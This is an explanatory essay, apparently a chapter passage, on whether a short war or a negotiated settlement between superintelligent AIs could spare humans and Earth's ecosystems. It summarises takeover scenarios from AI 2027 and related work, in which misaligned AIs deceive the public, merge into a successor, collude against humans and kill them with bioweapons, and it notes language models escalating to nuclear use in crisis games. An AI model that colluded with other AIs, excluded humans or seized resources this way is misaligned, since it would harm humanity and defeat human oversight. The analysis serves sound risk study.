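If AIs at war would ruin the Earth because neither can afford to slow down, a short war or an early settlement might save it. The argument runs:

1. Less fighting means less damage.
2. A settlement removes the pressure to race.
3. Without that pressure, sparing the Earth takes only a tiny share of an AI's resources.
4. So some AI with the power to spare the Earth does so.

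Christiano could accept every step if the AIs care slightly about people. Soares and Yudkowsky accept the claim about resources but reject the conclusion, because an indifferent AI would not give up even a tiny share. Thompson expects AIs to spare useful workers anyway, but in his model a settlement could leave people worse off, since they could no longer escape a harsh ruler by moving to its rival. Studies of nuclear famine and long blackouts predict that most deaths would come after the attacks end, so less fighting may not mean less damage.

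A settlement might also fail to end the race. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. If two AIs divided the Earth's land but set no limit on how fast each could build, each would likewise fear that the other would outgrow it and break the deal. To remove the pressure to race, they would have to guarantee each side a fixed share regardless of how fast it built, or limit the building.

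The settlement would also have to cover any other powerful AI that wanted rapid industrial growth, since a single one could ruin the Earth if the others didn't stop it.

### Damage that outlasts a short war

A short war would do the most to limit industrial damage. If the AIs double their industry every 30 days, ending the war a month earlier halves the number of factories and solar panels at the end. If energy use starts at today's level, a one-month war would only double it, which is far too little for waste heat to matter. A nine-month war could raise it enough to eventually warm the planet by about 7°C.

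But a war might be short because it began with an enormous attack. Suppose two AIs have equal forces and A destroys some of B's before B can respond. In Lanchester's model, with the same rate of losses as before, the rest of the war goes like this:

| Share of B's forces destroyed in the first strike | Days until B has none left | Share of A's forces that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 71% |
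| 60% | 4 | 92% |
| 90% | 1 | 99.5% |

An AI planning a surprise attack has a reason to make it as large as possible, because it can surprise its rival only once and the rival might destroy any weapons it holds back. If the AI could destroy 90 percent of its rival's forces only by using nuclear weapons or shutting down a continent's power grid, a one-day war could kill far more bystanders than a month of sabotage and drone attacks.

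A ceasefire wouldn't end the cooling and famine that can follow even a one-week nuclear war. It also wouldn't stop a disease from spreading or restore a wrecked power grid.

The winner could prevent many of these later deaths. If it started with as much electricity as the world now generates and doubled its supply every 30 days, after five months it would need less than 1 percent of its supply to feed everyone on the gas-grown microbes mentioned earlier. The world's food reserves might last about five months. But a winner that cared nothing for people would have no reason to feed them, so even after a very short war, the survivors' lives could depend on what the winner chose to do.

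### What human wars have done to wildlife

Human wars offer some evidence on whether less fighting means less damage to other species. *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (Daskin and Pringle, 2018) compared records of war with counts of elephants, antelopes and other large plant-eaters between 1946 and 2010. The study covered 253 populations of 36 species in 126 protected areas across 19 countries (Princeton University, *The ecological costs of war in Africa*, 2018).

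Animal numbers were stable in peaceful areas but fell even where there was war in only one year out of every 20 to 50. The frequency of war predicted changes in animal numbers better than any other factor Daskin and Pringle tested, including drought and the presence of minerals. The number of people killed in the fighting had no significant effect.

These results suggest that a short war would do less damage, since fewer years of war meant smaller declines. But a war that kills few people could still harm wildlife. Daskin told Princeton University that most of the harm seemed to come from social and economic breakdown, which left countries less able to protect wildlife. Soldiers and hungry people then hunted the animals for meat and ivory.

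If a war between AIs destroyed people's power grids and food supplies, they would hunt wild animals such as antelope for food. Wildlife could therefore suffer badly even if the AIs never fought near a nature reserve.

Wildlife can also recover. Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique lost most of its large animals in the country's civil war. By 2018, the total weight of nine large plant-eating species there was back to about 95 percent of its pre-war level, according to 15 aerial counts reported in *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019).

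The mix of species had changed, though. Elephants, hippos and buffalo fell from 89 percent of the weight before the war to 23 percent in 2018, when waterbuck, a kind of antelope, made up more than 74 percent. The recovery also depended on surviving animals, land where they could live, and people who reduced illegal hunting. After a war between AIs, the winner might cover such land with factories.

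Some wars have protected wildlife. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea shelters cranes, Asiatic black bears and goat-like Amur gorals. In Zimbabwe during the 1970s, elephant numbers grew, reportedly because the bush was too dangerous even for ivory poachers. But *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) concludes that such cases are exceptions. It cites a study of the tropics in which forests disappeared two to four times faster in areas with conflict, though the study did not account for differences in population density.

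These refuges exist because danger keeps people out. Land mines can keep out hunters and settlers, according to *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, but they would be less likely to deter an AI that could easily replace its robots. An empty strip between two AIs might save some animals from bulldozers, but it couldn't keep out smoke or heat.

Peace can also damage ecosystems. During Colombia's civil war, armed groups made people leave up to 30 percent of the forest standing, partly so the groups could hide in it. After the peace agreement, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled increased by 600 percent between 2017 and 2018, partly because the agreement opened land to farming and development.

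Daskin and Pringle still judge that the war reduced Colombia's forests overall, so a longer war would not have been better for the animals. But if two AIs both want to build on the land they are fighting over, peace could harm its wildlife as much as it harmed Colombia's forests.

### Whether the AIs could limit a war

Two AIs that couldn't avoid a war might still agree on things they wouldn't attack. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war with a simple game, in which each side's result depends on what both do:

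| | B limits its attacks | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its attacks | 0.4 each | A gets 0, B gets 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | A gets 0.3, B gets 0 | 0.1 each |

Each side does best by doing what the other does. If p is the chance that B limits its attacks, A's expected payoff is 0.4p if it limits its own and 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) if it wages total war. A should therefore limit its attacks only if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

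The economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals can find this confidence in a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. When people try to pick the same positive number without talking, most pick 1. Enemies can likewise stop at a coastline or avoid using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same limit. Schelling thought such limits worked better when each side could answer a violation in kind.

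Goldstein doubts that AIs and humans could agree to limit a war, but two AIs would both have data centres, factories and power stations, so each could offer to spare the other's.

But a limited war doesn't necessarily protect bystanders. In the Korean War, one of Schelling's examples, China and the United States fought in Korea and left each other's territory alone. By common estimates, the war killed two million or more Korean civilians. Two AIs might similarly agree to spare each other's data centres and fight over the farms and cities between them.

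"Leave the biosphere alone" would be a poor focal point for two AIs that are indifferent to life on Earth. In Goldstein's game, both sides gain if both hold back. These AIs would gain nothing from each other's restraint, and each would lose the use of land and energy by sparing the biosphere.

The warring AIs might still adopt other limits that happened to help living things. If both ran on solar power, for example, both would want to avoid burning cities, because the soot would block sunlight. They would also know that humans have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which could make a ban on their use an obvious choice. However, the language models in Payne's crisis games must have been trained on text about this history too, and nearly all of those games still escalated to nuclear use.

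If both AIs cared slightly about life on Earth, they would have a reason to agree to limit the damage, but the limit would have to be clear. Every mine and road harms some living thing, so neither AI could easily tell when the other had gone too far. Breaches of a ban on nuclear explosions or on building at sea would be easier to recognise. Superintelligences could also negotiate openly and measure each other's activity, so they might agree on an exact limit for waste heat. Each would still be tempted to exceed it, as with the joint pause discussed earlier.

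If only one of the AIs valued people, it might still be able to deter its rival from attacking cities. Goldstein mentions an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that enemies publish "price lists" for attacks. In Goldstein's version, each human city might be matched to a cluster of computers, and the AI that valued people could announce that it would destroy the cluster if its rival destroyed the city. This would give an indifferent rival a reason to spare the city, provided it believed the threat and valued the cluster more than what it would gain from the attack. However, the list would also show the rival which cities it could hold hostage.

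### Who gets a share in a settlement

Even a settlement that prevents any fighting might leave humans with nothing. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that powerful AIs would probably make a deal with each other at humanity's expense, even if they were enemies.

Ruthenis expects such AIs to learn how to specify their goals precisely. They could then build the joint successor that a value handshake requires and check that it served all of them. Humans who had failed to align their AIs would not know how to write their values into the successor, or how to tell whether anyone else had. An AI could help them, but it would gain nothing by adding them to the deal, and its share would shrink, for example from a half to a third if they joined two AIs as equal parties.

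The AIs could also negotiate with each other much faster and in more detail. Ruthenis compares humans to a tribe that two rival colonial powers want to exploit. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe. The second power learns of the plan and makes the first a better offer, and the two divide the land.

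A settlement between rivals can avert war and still harm those who had no part in it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, 14 governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. The powers avoided a war with each other over the Congo, which became the property of King Leopold II of Belgium. Millions of people there died under his rule.

A commenter objected that AIs partly aligned with humans would naturally form a coalition around human interests, while the others formed one against it, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The commenter also thought Ruthenis had the history of colonisation wrong, because colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other, and Native American peoples fared very differently depending partly on which power they allied with. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, and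 the commenter agreed that they generally didn't.

The coalition argument depends on some AIs valuing humans, while Ruthenis assumes that none do, so both could be right about different cases. Ruthenis gives a good reason to expect that humans would not get an equal share, but they could survive on far less. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so even a weak AI that valued humans might secure that much for them.

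A value handshake shows how weak the advocate could be. Suppose A would give up a fraction v of everything it could ever have to keep humans alive, while B would give up nothing. Their joint successor gives A's goals a weight of w and B's goals a weight of 1 − w. If sparing humans takes a fraction c of all resources, the successor spares them when:

w × v > c

If c is a billionth and the AIs have equal weight, A must be willing to give up more than two billionths. If A is much weaker, with a weight of 10 percent, it must be willing to give up more than ten billionths. A slight concern for humans could therefore survive a merger with an indifferent AI.

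A's concern for humans might not be enough to save them if A merged with a hostile AI. If B would give up a fraction u to be rid of humans, the left side becomes w × v − (1 − w) × u. With equal weights, A's concern would have to be stronger than B's dislike.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story about a settlement between superintelligences, describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. The rival AIs make a deal instead of fighting in both of the story's endings, but people survive in only one of them.

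In the "race" ending, the American AI, Agent-5, and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned. They persuade their governments to build huge robot economies and new weapons, then propose a peace treaty in 2029. A joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. The public believes it will serve America and China, but it serves the goals of the two AIs it replaced.

The treaty ends the arms race, but the factories keep spreading. By early 2030 they fill large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 then builds over the prairies and icecaps. A few months later it decides that people are too much in the way. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the end, animals and plants exist only as genomes and brain scans in a computer's memory.

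In this ending, Consensus-1 kills the people deliberately and its industrial expansion destroys the ecosystems; nobody dies in a war between the AIs. The AIs were at peace and had plenty of time, so they could easily have spared the Earth, but they had no reason to. According to a note in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 can be patient because starting to colonise space a few years later would lose it only a tiny part of what it could reach. According to another note, if the Earth had mattered to the AIs, they could have preserved it and taken material from Mercury and the asteroids instead.

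In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned AI and eventually builds Safer-4, which is aligned with the Americans who control it. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, admitting that it doesn't care about China and wants to spend the future gathering power and doing research.

Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of space. DeepCent-2 gets the rest and leaves the Earth to Safer-4. The two again build a Consensus-1, this time to enforce their agreement. Humans survive and settle the solar system, though a small committee may end up ruling them. The ending leaves the fate of wild ecosystems open.

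In these stories, people survive a settlement between AIs if one of the AIs represents them. The stories illustrate how the argument works, but they are not evidence of how likely either ending is. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control. Team members say the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

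Safer-4 is also the stronger side in its negotiation. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario written in 2026 with help from the same team, gives the humans' AI a harder problem. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of conventional weapons and are helping terrorists make biological ones. They would probably lose a war against Elara-3, an American AI aligned with humans. But Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, so the two AIs demand more than their strength would justify. They get 75 percent of space between them and leave the Earth to Elara-3.

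Elara-3's concern for people weakens its bargaining position, but it is also why people survive. The misaligned AIs can accept the deal because they want space and have little interest in Earth. If they had urgently needed Earth's factories and minerals, Elara-3 might have had much less to offer them.

The AIs in this scenario need almost a year to make enough chips for their joint successor. If industry kept doubling every 30 days during that time, it would grow more than 4,000-fold, enough to make much of the Earth unlivable. A settlement would therefore have to restrict growth from the start. The treaty in the scenario begins by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.

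The scenario's author thinks the deal could also have collapsed into a world war, and finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely. The author chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model, so stories like these could make settlements seem more likely than they are.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work from the team behind *AI 2027*, proposes a deal that humans would make themselves. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as one in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, check each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal between all the major world powers. Such a deal would avoid Ruthenis's problem, because humans would negotiate before any AI was powerful enough to exclude them.

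### Four ways the conflict could go

The outcomes below assume that the AIs are powerful enough not to need human workers. In the two war cases, neither AI values humans. If the winner did value them, it could save many of the people still alive when the fighting ended.

| Case | Likely fate of people | Likely fate of ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| Short war | Very few deaths if the AIs attack only software, but possibly billions if they burn cities or destroy power grids. The winner's expansion probably kills the survivors. | Mostly intact after a war fought with software, but many extinctions after a large nuclear war. The winner's expansion then destroys most of what is left. |
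| Long war | Most people die from attacks, hunger or the loss of land, and heat could kill the rest if industry grows fast enough. | Widespread destruction, and a mass extinction if waste heat reaches about a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. |
| Early settlement, and no party values humans | Few deaths at first. Later almost everyone dies, either because industry takes what they need or because the AIs remove them as a nuisance. | Industry destroys nearly everything except some microbes. |
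| Early settlement, and one party values humans | Most people survive if the deal holds and that party wants to keep them alive as they are. | Much survives if that party also values nature or leaves people to live on the open Earth. If it keeps them in shelters, most other species could still die out. |
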